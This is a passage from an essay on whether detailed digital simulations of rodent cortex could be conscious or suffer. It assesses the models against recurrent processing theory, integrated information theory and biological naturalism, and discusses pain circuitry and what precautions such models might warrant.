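
He sorts visual functions by what happens to them when people or animals don't consciously see:

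| Function | Does it need conscious vision, according to Lamme? |
|---|---|
| Detecting edges, motion and colour; recognising categories such as faces | No; it continues under anaesthesia |
| Working out colours in changing light; filling in illusory shapes | Partly; experiments disagree |
| Grouping features into objects and separating figure from background | Yes, though it doesn't need attention |
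| Remembering, deciding and reporting | These add nothing to the visual process |

The main tests of the Allen V1 models concern the first row. The team checked firing rates and preferences for angle and direction, and real V1 neurons keep such preferences under anaesthesia. On Lamme's theory, the models' best-known successes are almost irrelevant to whether they have experiences, because a model of an unconscious mouse could pass the same tests.

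The hidden square would be a better test. Suppose model neurons fire 12 times a second when the lines they respond to belong to the square, and 8 times when the same lines belong to the background. Dividing the difference by the sum gives a score of 4/20, or 0.2. A score of zero would mean that the neurons respond equally to both. Researchers would have to measure neurons that respond to lines well inside the square, since local inhibition could easily produce a difference near its edges. No published study of the V1 models seems to have run this test. Chen, Scherr and Maass trained their version to compare angles and detect changed images, which doesn't require separating an object from its background.

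The whole mouse cortex simulation has the feedback connections that the V1 models lack, but its developers ran it without detailed sensory input, so it had no visual scene to organise. A dreamer also organises scenes without much input, but does so with connections shaped by years of seeing, and the simulation has had no such training. The simulation's passive dendrites may also weaken the effect of feedback on the cell bodies.

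Someone could try to fill these gaps by connecting the filters from the V1 model to the simulated whole cortex, showing it the square and checking whether the later difference appears. They could then cut the feedback and see whether the difference shrinks, as it does in mice. Computing time wouldn't be the obstacle, since at 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, 200 half-second trials would take less than an hour on Fugaku.

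If the experiment worked, the simulation would meet both indicators. Anyone who accepts Lamme's theory as it stands, and thinks digital systems can have experiences, would have to conclude that the simulation probably saw the square. The published simulation falls well short of that, but researchers know how to investigate the gap.

Tsuchiya and van Boxtel (2010) challenge the theory itself in *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?*. They doubt that recurrence is necessary or sufficient for consciousness. They cite recordings of recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects the subject doesn't consciously see, and suggest that forward signals alone might give a conscious impression of a scene's gist.

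Lamme holds that people can have an experience they fail to report, so a lack of report doesn't show a lack of experience. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that recurrence is then the only evidence for such an experience, which makes the theory hard to test. In people, we can at least study cases where recurrence and reports occur together. The simulated cortex never reports anything, so any argument that it has experiences would have to rely on the theory alone.

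### The small network argument

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) raised a problem for theories like Lamme's by asking how small a network could be and still meet each theory's stated condition for consciousness.

Very small systems can meet conditions that theories of consciousness propose. Two neurons that send signals to each other are a recurrent system. Three connected neurons can fire in synchrony, which some theories have linked to consciousness. Seven can select one of several competing inputs and maintain it. A thermostat, which connects a sensor to a switch, forms a simple loop of perception and action. For each condition, either the tiny system that meets it is conscious or the condition isn't sufficient for consciousness.

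Neuron count alone seems a poor guide to whether a network is conscious. Herzog and colleagues ask us to imagine a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours. There is no clear reason to think it more conscious than a chain of three. Size may still matter in a network with richer connections, but then the connections explain why. The 9 million neurons in the simulation of the whole mouse cortex therefore add to the case for experience only if we can say what they do together that a few neurons can't.

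Perhaps consciousness requires a complex network. Under one proposal, a precursor of integrated information theory, that means a group of neurons with strong connections inside the group, weak connections to everything else and many possible states. Herzog and colleagues designed a network of nine neurons that meets these criteria. The neurons form three groups of three, and each neuron's state can be written as a string of ones and zeros. The three neurons in a group all take the majority value for the first digit in 100 milliseconds, for the second in 50, for the third in 25, and so on. Ten digits allow 1,024 states, and the group settles all ten in just under 200 milliseconds.

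This example is less convincing than the others. A neuron that can hold 1,024 states and follow a voting schedule is itself complicated, so the network is small only if we ignore what happens inside each neuron. But the paper is right that anyone who bases a theory on complexity has to say which measure they are using, how much is enough, and why.

Adding attention as a requirement does little to rule out very small or simple systems, because one extra input from a second small group of neurons can strengthen some signals over others. Adding intelligence doesn't help much either, since a pocket calculator works out the square root of 2 better than most people. Even global workspace theory seems to have this problem. At least on a literal reading, a few groups of neurons would have the bottleneck and broadcast it requires if they competed and the winner sent its signal back to every group.

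Other people accept the conclusion and say that two connected neurons have a very faint experience. Herzog and colleagues answer that this makes it hard to explain why a person has one experience instead of many. If two small conscious networks become connected, they might merge, stay separate or produce additional subjects, and the theory doesn't let us predict which. The Allen V1 model contains an enormous number of small loops, but so does much ordinary software, so this view gives no special reason to worry about the model.

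In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme notes that many theories seem to imply that consciousness is almost everywhere, and asks what "missing ingredients" might set a lower limit on it. His emphasis on organising a scene rules out two neurons, but it may not rule out much software. A phone can separate a person from the background to blur the background, and an engineer could build a program that does this with recurrent connections. Few people would think that such a program gave the phone experiences.

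A better reply is that scientists developed these theories to explain the difference between seeing and not seeing in a working brain. Kozuch's *A new low* describes the local version of recurrent theory as the claim that recurrent activity in visual cortex is necessary and sufficient for visual consciousness if certain background conditions hold. Two neurons on a bench lack those conditions, so the theory does not imply that they are conscious, even if their activity is recurrent.

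Requiring background conditions rescues the theory but weakens the case that the simulations have experiences. The conditions might include signals from the thalamus and brainstem, which the cortical models lack or replace with noise. Until someone specifies the conditions, finding recurrence in a model of V1 shows only that the model meets one of the theory's requirements.

### What a direct test of two theories found

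According to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a 2022 review listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 found more than 200. Most of the evidence for each theory comes from experiments by its own supporters.

The Cogitate Consortium got supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory to agree in advance on what each theory predicted. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The team showed 256 people clearly visible images, such as faces and objects, for different lengths of time, and measured their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes already implanted inside the skull.

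Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared, as the workspace updated its contents. The team mostly failed to find it, and the prefrontal cortex carried less information about some features of the images than they had expected. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. They didn't, although some visual areas stayed active for about that long.

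Both theories also got some predictions right, and their supporters can revise the details without giving up their central ideas. The test didn't include recurrent processing theory, higher-order theories or theories based on the brainstem. It also studied people with whole, awake brains, so even a clear win for one theory might not have applied to a piece of cortex alone.

The result is a reason not to rely on any one theory, either to dismiss the models or to worry about them. But the choice of theory makes less difference here than it might. Suppose someone gives recurrent processing theory and global workspace theory a 25 percent chance each. They give the whole mouse cortex a one-in-ten chance of experience if the first is true, a one-in-fifty chance if the second is, and no chance under the higher-order, attention schema and brainstem theories. The total is 2.5 + 0.5, or 3 percent,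 leaving aside theories nobody has thought of yet and assuming that digital experience is possible. These figures are invented, but with almost any plausible ones, most of the total would come from recurrent processing theory, so new evidence about that theory should change our view of the models most.

In the table below, "partly met" means that a model has some of what the theory requires but lacks, or hasn't been shown to have, something else it requires.

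| Theory | Blue Brain cortex models | Allen V1 models | Whole mouse cortex | Retina models | CA1 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Partly met: recurrence within one sensory area, no exchange with higher areas | Partly met: recurrence within V1, no responsive feedback, no figure-ground test | Partly met: feedback between areas, but no scene to organise | Not met: Lamme counts retinal processing as unconscious | Not met: not a sensory area, and little excitation between pyramidal cells |
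| Global workspace | Not met: one specialised area | Not met: nothing to broadcast to | Partly met: many connected areas, but no known bottleneck or broadcast | Not met: nothing receives the output | Not met: nothing receives the output |
| Higher-order | Not met: nothing monitors the activity | Not met: nothing separates signal from noise | Not met: has frontal areas, but no known monitoring | Not met: no monitoring | Not met: no monitoring |
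| Attention schema | Not met: no model of attention | Not met: neurons compete, but nothing represents the competition | Not met: no known model of attention | Not met: no model of attention | Not met: no model of attention |
| Brainstem and bodily regulation | Not met: no brainstem or body | Not met: no brainstem or body | Not met: cortex only | Not met: no brainstem or body | Not met: imitates acetylcholine at most, with no body to regulate |

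## Whether a digital model of neurons can have experiences at all

The theories in the last section could support the view that the models have experiences only if digital systems can have experiences at all. On that assumption, the model of the whole mouse cortex had a 3 percent chance of having experiences in that section's invented example. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the assumption is true would have to lower this to 1 percent.

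Functionalists think a digital model of neurons could in principle have experiences, because they think the right organisation is enough for experience. Biological naturalists think that only a living system can be conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* places integrated information theory (IIT) outside both camps. IIT allows experience in some machines, but its supporters deny that an ordinary computer could get a mind like ours by running the right program.

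### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument for functionalism is a thought experiment in which a conscious person's brain is replaced in small steps. In 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined swapping a person's neurons for microchips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a robot surgeon that simulates a thin layer of a patient's brain on a computer. The patient stays awake and can press a button to switch between the layer and its simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty.

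In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips. If the person ended up with no experience, it must have disappeared at some point. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron took the person from full experience to none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, then at some stage the person looked at a tomato and had only a faint experience of red. But the chips do what the neurons did, so the person would still say and believe that the red was vivid. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a clear-headed person could be so wrong about their own experience.

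Chalmers uses a switch like Moravec's to argue that the experience wouldn't change in kind either. Suppose a silicon copy of someone's visual cortex produced an experience of blue where the neurons produced red. Each press of the switch would change the colour they experienced when looking at a tomato, but they wouldn't notice, because the copy affects their thoughts and words exactly as the neurons do. Chalmers concludes that two systems organised the same way at a fine enough level of detail have the same experiences.

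The argument relies heavily on trusting the person's reports. Someone who doubts that a silicon brain feels anything already thinks it would report vivid red while experiencing nothing, and has no obvious reason to trust a half-silicon brain more. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only neurons and similar cells can have the required organisation. The argument assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does, but doesn't show that anyone could build such a chip.

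### Whether the argument covers the existing models

None of the existing models could replace the tissue it represents. If a surgeon replaced a person's V1 with a network like the Allen model, the person would presumably see badly and report it. The replacement argument works only if the person's reports stay the same. A rat with the Blue Brain column in place of a piece of its cortex might behave normally, but only because it can do without so small a piece.

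No two rats have the same wiring, and presumably they can all feel, so the models might have experiences even if they don't match any particular rat. A model with typical wiring might resemble a rat that could have lived. But nobody knows whether the models' errors are as small as the differences between healthy rats, and some omissions, such as that of neuromodulators, are clearly larger than those differences.

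Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, put the hope that an imperfect copy is good enough into a formula:

d_Q ≤ L × d_K

Here d_K is how much two systems differ in organisation, d_Q is how much their experiences differ, and L is how sensitive experience is to organisation. If L is 2 and d_K is 0.1, the experiences differ by at most 0.2. Nobody can yet measure any of these quantities for a model and a piece of cortex. The formula can't hold if experience has a sharp threshold, because a tiny change in organisation could then switch it on or off.

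Moravec's simulated layers also remain connected to the rest of the patient's brain, while a component simulation is not connected to a brain. The argument therefore shows at most that a perfect model of a piece of cortex would be as likely to have experiences as the same piece alone in a dish, with the same artificial input.

### Integrated information theory and the computer's hardware

Giulio Tononi, who introduced integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004, starts from features he thinks every experience has. One is unity. A person sees a whole scene rather than separate left and right halves. IIT requires matching features in the physical system that has the experience. The system must affect itself, and do so as a whole.

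To test whether a system counts as a whole, we can imagine cutting it in two and ask how much less its present state then constrains its past and future. For example, if two switches each copy the other's position at every step, they count as a whole because cutting the links between them destroys this relationship. They wouldn't if each copied only its own position, since separating them would then change nothing.

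The number φ measures what a system would lose if it were cut in the least damaging way. When candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ counts, and Tononi calls it a complex. A second number, Φ, is the sum of the causal relationships within the complex and, according to the theory, measures how much experience it has.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, suggest that a nearly silent cortex could have experiences as long as its neurons were able to fire. On this view, the neurons' ability to fire matters more than their actual activity. If a drug disabled the same neurons, they would stop contributing to experience, even though they would be no quieter than before.

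In the same paper, Tononi and Koch consider a computer that simulates a brain down to its synapses, using the Blue Brain column as an illustration. They argue that such a computer doesn't have the brain's causal powers, just as a computer simulating a giant star doesn't have the star's mass and so doesn't bend space around itself. In their view, whether the computer has experiences depends on its hardware, which they suspect would break up into many tiny complexes, each made of a few transistors. Koch, who also co-authored the Allen models of V1, has argued that even a perfect simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing".

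The star comparison assumes that experience is more like mass than like a calculation, which functionalists deny. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) gave a more formal argument in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applying IIT's mathematics to a computer small enough to analyse. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. The team designed a basic computer of 117 units to simulate a system of four simple units that affect each other. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the original system, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the original indefinitely.

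The original four units form one complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. For comparison, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives a Φ of about 21 for a three-unit system.

Findlay and colleagues then simulated a different four-unit system. Its causal structure was very different from the first system's, but the computer's causal structure hardly changed. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units didn't reproduce the simulated system's structure either. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the design of ordinary computers, in which signals have to pass through a few central bottlenecks, and argue that the same would happen in a computer of any size. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate φ for a supercomputer, so the claim about brain simulations extrapolates from a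 very small machine.

According to IIT, a piece of living cortex might therefore have some experience, particularly if its neurons can still affect each other in many different ways, but an accurate simulation of that piece has none of its own. The computer's tiny complexes might each have a trace of experience, but it would be much the same if the computer were forecasting the weather.

Under IIT, the answer also depends on the hardware. Neuromorphic chips contain circuits that behave like neurons and connect directly to each other, and Tononi and Koch allow that such hardware might one day be as conscious as a person. If the same model of V1 ran on a supercomputer and on neuromorphic chips, IIT might imply that only the neuromorphic machine had an experience corresponding to the model.

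### Objections to integrated information theory

One objection to IIT is that it implies very simple things have experiences. Tononi and Koch accept that a light sensor wired to a one-bit memory has a minimal experience. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough array of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain without doing anything that anyone would call intelligent. Many people think this example shows that IIT is wrong, but Tononi accepts it and argues that intuitions about such cases are unreliable.

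The replacement argument is also awkward for IIT, and Shanahan (2015) uses versions of it in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* to criticise the theory's supporters. If a surgeon replaced someone's neurons with parts of an ordinary computer, the person would go on describing vivid experiences, but according to IIT those experiences would mostly be gone. Defenders can reply that reports are reliable in evolved brains but not in computers. However, they relied on people's reports to test IIT, so it's uncomfortable for them to then use the theory to decide which reports to ignore.

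Another objection, made by Adrien Doerig and colleagues in 2019, is that IIT is either false or untestable. For any network with feedback, engineers can build a larger network without feedback that gives the same outputs over a limited time. IIT implies that the larger network has no experience, but Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment based on what the two networks do could confirm this difference. Supporters reply that scientists can test the theory in brains and then extend it to machines, as they do with other theories.

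Kanai and Ma question the rule that only the highest φ counts. A computer might have one causal structure at the level of its transistors and another at the level of the neurons it simulates. If experience could occur at more than one level, the simulated neurons might have experiences even if the transistors did too. But without the rule, it would be hard to explain in IIT why a brain has one experience instead of many overlapping ones.

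### Biological views

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can't be enough for a mind. He imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. His answers might be perfect, but he wouldn't understand them. In Searle's view, brains produce minds through their physical causal powers, much as stomachs digest food, and a program has no such powers of its own. He accepted that a machine made of something other than neurons could have a mind if it had the same powers, but nobody knows what those powers are.

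Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), proposes life itself as a more specific candidate. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself and uses energy to avoid falling apart. Seth thinks the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive, and that conscious experience probably grows out of this task. He also doubts that we can separate what a brain computes from what it is made of the way we can with a computer.

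A neuron's spikes may partly serve the cell's own needs. In 2023, Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed that neurons with little input sometimes fire to use up energy that would otherwise cause damaging chemicals to build up inside them. A neuron in the Blue Brain column never fires for this reason, because the model doesn't include the cell's energy supply. The builders could add equations for it, but the simulated cell still couldn't starve or poison itself.

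*Life as Plasmas* (2026) makes a related argument, based on physics, that a conscious system must sustain itself against decay. It criticizes integrated information theory (IIT) for not requiring this.

Biological views explain why every system we confidently call conscious is alive, but so does the fact that evolution has produced only living things. Hearts and kidneys are also alive but probably feel nothing, so being alive isn't enough for experience. Seth's case would be much stronger if researchers identified a biological process that affects experience other than by changing how neurons interact.

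### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

Searle argued that simulating a brain need not produce experience, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists reply that some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated calculator that adds 17 and 25 to get 42 has really added them. If experience also consists of performing a computation, a computer that simulates the computation performs it too, and so has the experience. The disagreement is about whether experience is computational, like addition, or depends on physical properties that the simulation lacks, like wetness.

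The reply needs a limit, because it would be absurd to count just any description of a brain as conscious. Kanai and Ma require that a system's own states affect each other in the right way, including when something disturbs them. One of their examples stores two bits, x and y, and outputs x. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If both bits start at 0, the outputs are 0 before any input and then 0, 1, 0 after the inputs 1, 0, 1.

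A recording of these outputs produces the same outputs as the system, but it doesn't perform the computation. We can tell because if we set y to 0 after the first step, the system's third output changes from 1 to 0, while the recording's is still 1.

A running brain simulation differs from a recording because changing a stored voltage partway through changes later spikes. Changing one frame in a saved animation of the simulated mouse cortex wouldn't change the frames after it, so playing the animation doesn't repeat any experience the original simulation may have had.

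Kanai and Ma don't claim that existing simulations meet their full standard, which also requires the simulated voltages to function as states of the machine itself, not just as labels we attach to its memory. Whether they do so in ordinary computers is an open question. Kanai and Ma argue that critics of simulated consciousness should say exactly what the simulation lacks. Seth's answer is metabolism, and Tononi's is the right physical causes. Functionalists still have to show that neither is necessary.

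### The replay argument

Which computation a system performs depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) use this point to argue against functionalism in *Does neural computation feel like something?*. They used NEURON, the program behind the Blue Brain models, to simulate five identical neurons with two inputs. Green light switches on both inputs, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on only one input, and only one neuron fires. The five neurons stand in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is enough for experience, though nobody thinks these five actually see green.

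The team recorded each neuron's voltage during green light, then played it back with a simulated voltage clamp, which compares a neuron's voltage with the recorded value and injects current to correct any difference. With no light, or with red light, the clamp supplied the missing input and the network behaved as if the light were green. With green light, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamp injected nothing.

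In that last case, the neurons excited each other just as they would have without the clamp. But the clamp would have forced them through the green pattern even if the light had been red, so the network no longer computed the difference between colours.

This creates a conflict between three claims:

1. Experience depends on computation, including what the system would have done in other circumstances.
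2. Switching on the clamp changes the computation, even if the clamp never has to act.
3. A device that never acts can't change anyone's experience.

Biological naturalists can reject the first claim. In their view, the living cells do the same things in both cases, so the experience is the same. Gidon and colleagues also take the result as a reason to doubt that computation produces consciousness.

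Supporters of IIT reject the third. They hold that silent neurons contribute to experience because of what they could do, so they accept that an idle clamp reduces experience by limiting what the neurons could do.

Functionalists can reject either the second or the third. Rejecting the third means accepting that an idle device can dim or remove an experience, which is strange but not contradictory. Rejecting the second seems better to me at first glance.

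A glass wrapped in thick packing is still fragile, even though it won't break if dropped. Likewise, the neurons might keep their ability to respond to red even though the clamp would block the response.

Kanai and Ma answer a similar, older puzzle by counting only the parts that help produce the system's present state. This rule would exclude an idle clamp, which doesn't help produce that state. But they also identify a system's organisation by how it responds to disturbances, and the clamp would cancel any disturbance to a neuron's voltage. Functionalists who adopt this answer have to explain why the clamp should be ignored when testing how the system responds.

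A cruder replay overwrites each neuron's voltage, so the neurons no longer affect each other. Functionalists can say that this doesn't repeat the experience because the computation is gone, but anyone who thinks the activity alone is enough has to say that it does. In an earlier paper, from 2022, Gidon, Aru and Larkum pointed out that on this second view the neurons could be disconnected and scattered and would still share one experience, as long as each replayed its part.

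The argument applies to living neurons as much as to simulated ones, so it gives no special reason to doubt that simulations feel. It does help in assessing the prepared input that most of the models receive. Gidon and colleagues compare this kind of control to green glasses, which make everything look green but leave the brain's own computation intact. Prepared spikes from the thalamus similarly leave the model's own computation intact. Prepared feedback from higher areas is more of a problem if the relevant computation includes those areas, because part of that computation is then a recording.

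### Speed, time steps and missing chemistry

The simulation of the whole mouse cortex runs up to 32 times slower than real time. For most functionalists, this doesn't affect whether it has experiences, because each state still leads to the next in the right way. On this view, an experience that lasts a tenth of a second in a mouse could take about three seconds to compute but wouldn't feel any longer. If the simulation could suffer, a slow run would contain no more suffering than a fast one.

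A functionalist could instead hold that the computation must keep pace with a real body and its surroundings. That would count against slow simulations of whole animals, but the existing models have no body to keep pace with.

According to IIT, the simulation's speed is irrelevant because the simulated neurons themselves don't have the experience. Speed could matter for neuromorphic hardware, because under IIT experience occurs at the timescale at which φ is highest. BrainScaleS, a neuromorphic system that Marshall and colleagues suggest studying, runs about a thousand times faster than biological neurons, so any experience it had might be correspondingly brief. In Seth's view, slowing a living brain could matter a great deal because its cells need a steady supply of energy, but a simulation isn't alive at any speed.

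Time steps matter to functionalists only if they change the computation. The example neuron in the first section should reach −63.68 mV after 20 milliseconds. With the simplest version of Euler's method, the error is about 0.002 mV for steps of 0.025 milliseconds, 0.09 mV for steps of 1 millisecond, and 0.5 mV for steps of 5 milliseconds. Even the largest of these errors is harmless for a neuron far from its threshold. But a spike lasts only about a millisecond, so a model that calculates the shape of each spike can't use steps of 5 milliseconds.

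Small errors can also make a neuron near its threshold fire early or late, and the effects can spread through a recurrent network. Real neurons are noisy too, so a functionalist can hold that a few shifted spikes change at most what the network experiences, not whether it experiences anything. Someone who thinks experience depends on continuous electrical or chemical processes would object to discrete steps of any size.

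Missing chemistry is a more serious problem for functionalists. Acetylcholine changes how neurons respond to each other, so leaving it out changes the organisation. Leaving out a molecule that only repairs the cell membrane might not matter over a few seconds. Chalmers's principle requires the same organisation at a fine enough level of detail. In his thought experiment, the level is fine enough if the person goes on behaving and thinking as before. A simulated piece of cortex has no behaviour or thoughts to check, so functionalists can't use this test to decide which chemicals a model needs.

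Adding the chemistry to a simulation would strengthen the case that it has experiences under functionalism, but not under the other two views. According to IIT, experience depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, which would stay the same if it ran a longer program with more equations. Biological naturalists think experience requires real biological processes, and simulating the chemistry doesn't make those processes happen.

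## Pain, pleasure and how much caution the models warrant

A simulated patch of cortex could have experiences without ever suffering, if none of them felt good or bad. Brain damage provides unusually direct evidence on this point, because it sometimes leaves a person able to feel pain without minding it. Most of the models lack the brain areas that seem to make pain unpleasant.

### Locating a pain and minding it

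The pain of a pinprick has a location, an intensity and a sharp quality, and it is also unpleasant. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel used the name "pain asymbolia" for a condition in which people feel pain but don't react to it as something bad. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six people with the condition. The patients could tell sharp from dull, but they didn't pull away from painful stimuli, and some smiled during the tests. All six had damage to the insula, an area of cortex folded beneath the side of the brain.

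Markus Ploner and colleagues reported roughly the opposite in 1999. A stroke had damaged a man's right somatosensory cortex. When the team applied painful laser pulses to his left hand, he couldn't describe the sensation or locate it more precisely than somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. But he found it clearly unpleasant and wanted it to stop.

Work on healthy people suggests that the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, is also involved in minding pain. In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues asked hypnotised volunteers to put a hand in painfully hot water. Suggesting that the pain was either more or less unpleasant changed activity in the cingulate cortex but not in the primary somatosensory cortex. In 2001, Joshua Johansen and colleagues found a similar division in rats. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate still licked and lifted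 a paw after a painful injection, but no longer avoided the place where they had received it.

The division between the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness is less neat than this suggests. In 2016, Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a man who had lost most of his insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides, and who still found pain unpleasant. Either other areas of cortex can make pain unpleasant, or deeper brain structures contribute much of the unpleasantness. The philosopher Colin Klein doubts that asymbolia removes one component of pain. Some patients ignore threats as well as pinpricks, so he thinks they have stopped caring about what happens to their bodies.

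### Which models include the relevant areas

The Blue Brain cortex models simulate the area that helps locate a touch. If they had any experience, evidence from patients suggests it would be something like a tingle or pressure and would not be unpleasant. Even in a whole brain, this area rarely produces pain by itself. In 2012, Laure Mazzola and colleagues reviewed more than 4,000 electrical stimulations of the cortex in patients awaiting epilepsy surgery. About one in seventy caused pain, and the painful sites were in the back of the insula and the cortex beside it.

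The experimenters haven't simulated an injury either. Isbister and colleagues stimulated the 2026 model with spikes recorded during a whisker flick and light contact with an object, neither of which hurts a rat.

The simulation of the whole mouse cortex contains the insula and anterior cingulate, so it can't be dismissed on the same grounds. But it lacks the structures these areas work with, such as the amygdala, the hypothalamus, and the parts of the thalamus and brainstem that carry signals about injury. In 2019, Gregory Corder and colleagues silenced a group of neurons in the amygdalas of mice. The mice still jerked a paw away from a painful stimulus but made much less effort to escape or tend the paw afterwards. Without these structures, activity in a simulated cingulate cortex neither registers damage nor drives any attempt to avoid it.

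Pleasure seems to depend on deep structures at least as much as pain does. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes even after surgeons have disconnected everything above the brainstem. Kent Berridge and colleagues have found small sites in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, both beneath the cortex, where drugs strengthen a rat's response to sweetness. They have also found such sites in the insula and frontal cortex, so the cortex may contribute. These reactions don't prove that the rat enjoys anything.

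It would therefore be rash to assume that experience in the whole-cortex model would be neutral, or that it would be bad. Electrical stimulation of one part of the human cingulate cortex makes people laugh and feel amused, and nobody can tell what noise in a simulated cingulate would correspond to.

### Simulated seizures

The bursts in the Blue Brain model look a little like epilepsy, and some modellers simulate seizures on purpose. Romani and colleagues note that researchers used earlier models of the hippocampus to study how epilepsy starts in CA3, the area that sends input to CA1.

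A seizure that starts near the amygdala can cause sudden terror, and one that starts in the back of the insula can cause pain. But Fabienne Picard has studied patients whose seizures, which probably start in the front of the insula, begin with intense bliss. What a seizure feels like depends on where it starts and what it disturbs, so synchronised firing by itself is no sign of distress. The models of somatosensory cortex and CA1 don't include an amygdala, so a burst in them can't spread to one.

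The Virtual Brain, a simulation platform, covers more of the brain than the CA3 models do. It simulates seizures across a patient's whole brain to help surgeons plan an operation. In the version for epilepsy, each region has about five changing quantities that describe the average behaviour of its tissue. A model with 80 regions would have around 400 such quantities and no individual neurons. The simulated seizure is a change in the rhythm of these quantities, so the argument from likeness gives hardly any reason to think it hurts, even though the model covers the whole brain.

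### Applying Sandberg's principle to a piece of brain

Sandberg's rule, the best known for cases like these, is that people should treat an emulation as though it "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). They should therefore act as if an emulated mouse might suffer, though Sandberg doesn't claim that it would.

He wrote the rule for emulations. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes his definition, which involves scanning a particular brain and producing software with essentially the same internal causal structure. None of the component simulations meets this definition, because their wiring is typical of a species rather than copied from an individual. Someone could still apply the rule as a precaution, but the "original" would then be a piece of tissue cut off from its brain and fed artificial signals.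 For the 2015 column, this would be close to the tissue neuroscientists handle every day.

To make a brain slice, a researcher kills a rat, cuts its brain into sheets about 0.3 millimetres thick and keeps them in oxygenated salt solution, where the neurons stay alive for hours. A slice with 5 millimetres of cortex along its edge and the full 2.1 millimetres of depth contains about 3.2 cubic millimetres of cortex, eleven times the volume of the column. At the density Markram and colleagues measured, that amounts to over 300,000 neurons. Researchers routinely provoke seizure-like activity in slices by changing the solution, without adding painkillers.

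The law protects laboratory rats but not slices of their brain tissue. The European Union's 2010 directive on animal research regulates how laboratories may kill an animal for its tissue, but it doesn't count the killing as an experimental procedure and sets no welfare rules for the tissue afterwards. For slices of human cortex left over from surgery, ethics committees consider the patient's consent and privacy. Lawmakers may be wrong to leave slices unprotected, but anyone who wants to protect the simulated column has to explain why a living slice should get less protection, when it has more neurons and real chemistry, and there is no doubt that brain tissue can support experience.

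The comparison with a slice is limited, because modellers can give the column conditions closer to those in a living animal and run it for as long as they like. The larger Blue Brain model and the model of the whole mouse cortex are also bigger than any slice. For those two, the pig-brain experiment that Vrselja and colleagues published in 2019 is a better guide to what caution might look like.

The Yale team obtained the heads of pigs that a slaughterhouse had killed for food, so the usual rules for animal research didn't apply. They still used a drug to suppress neural activity, partly because resting cells need less energy and are more likely to recover, and partly for the ethical reason that they didn't want to risk restoring awareness. They monitored the brains for organised electrical activity throughout, and had anaesthetics and cooling ready in case any appeared.

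That was a sensible precaution for a whole brain that included a brainstem and whose areas were still connected. It also didn't hinder the research, because the team wanted to study cells and didn't need the brain to work. Modellers of cortex can't do the same, because they want to study the coordinated activity itself. They would need a reason to think the activity is harmful before giving it up.

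### How much concern the models deserve

Sandberg trained as a computational neuroscientist. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalls turning off his office computer and wondering whether he had killed the neural network on it. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he stepped on. He asks modellers only to keep the question open, and not to let "it's just a simulation" become an unexamined habit as the models grow. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release about his paper, more strongly urges modellers to "safeguard against software suffering".

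He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, or building them without pain systems. The component models already happen to lack pain systems. Virtual painkillers wouldn't do much for them, because drugs like morphine act largely in the spinal cord, the brainstem and other places the models don't include.

Thomas Metzinger wants to go much further and ban attempts to create artificial consciousness. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes his argument that the first conscious machines would be badly defective, would experience their defects, and would have no one to represent them on an ethics committee. A patch of cortex is about as incomplete as a conscious system could be, but lacking a body would distress only something that can notice the lack or wants to move, and the models show no sign of either. Metzinger's argument applies much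 better to a damaged emulation of a whole animal.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes a middle position. Leonardo's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a review of his book, quotes his advice that precautions "should be proportionate to the identified risks". By "sentience" he means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with a choice between three labels:

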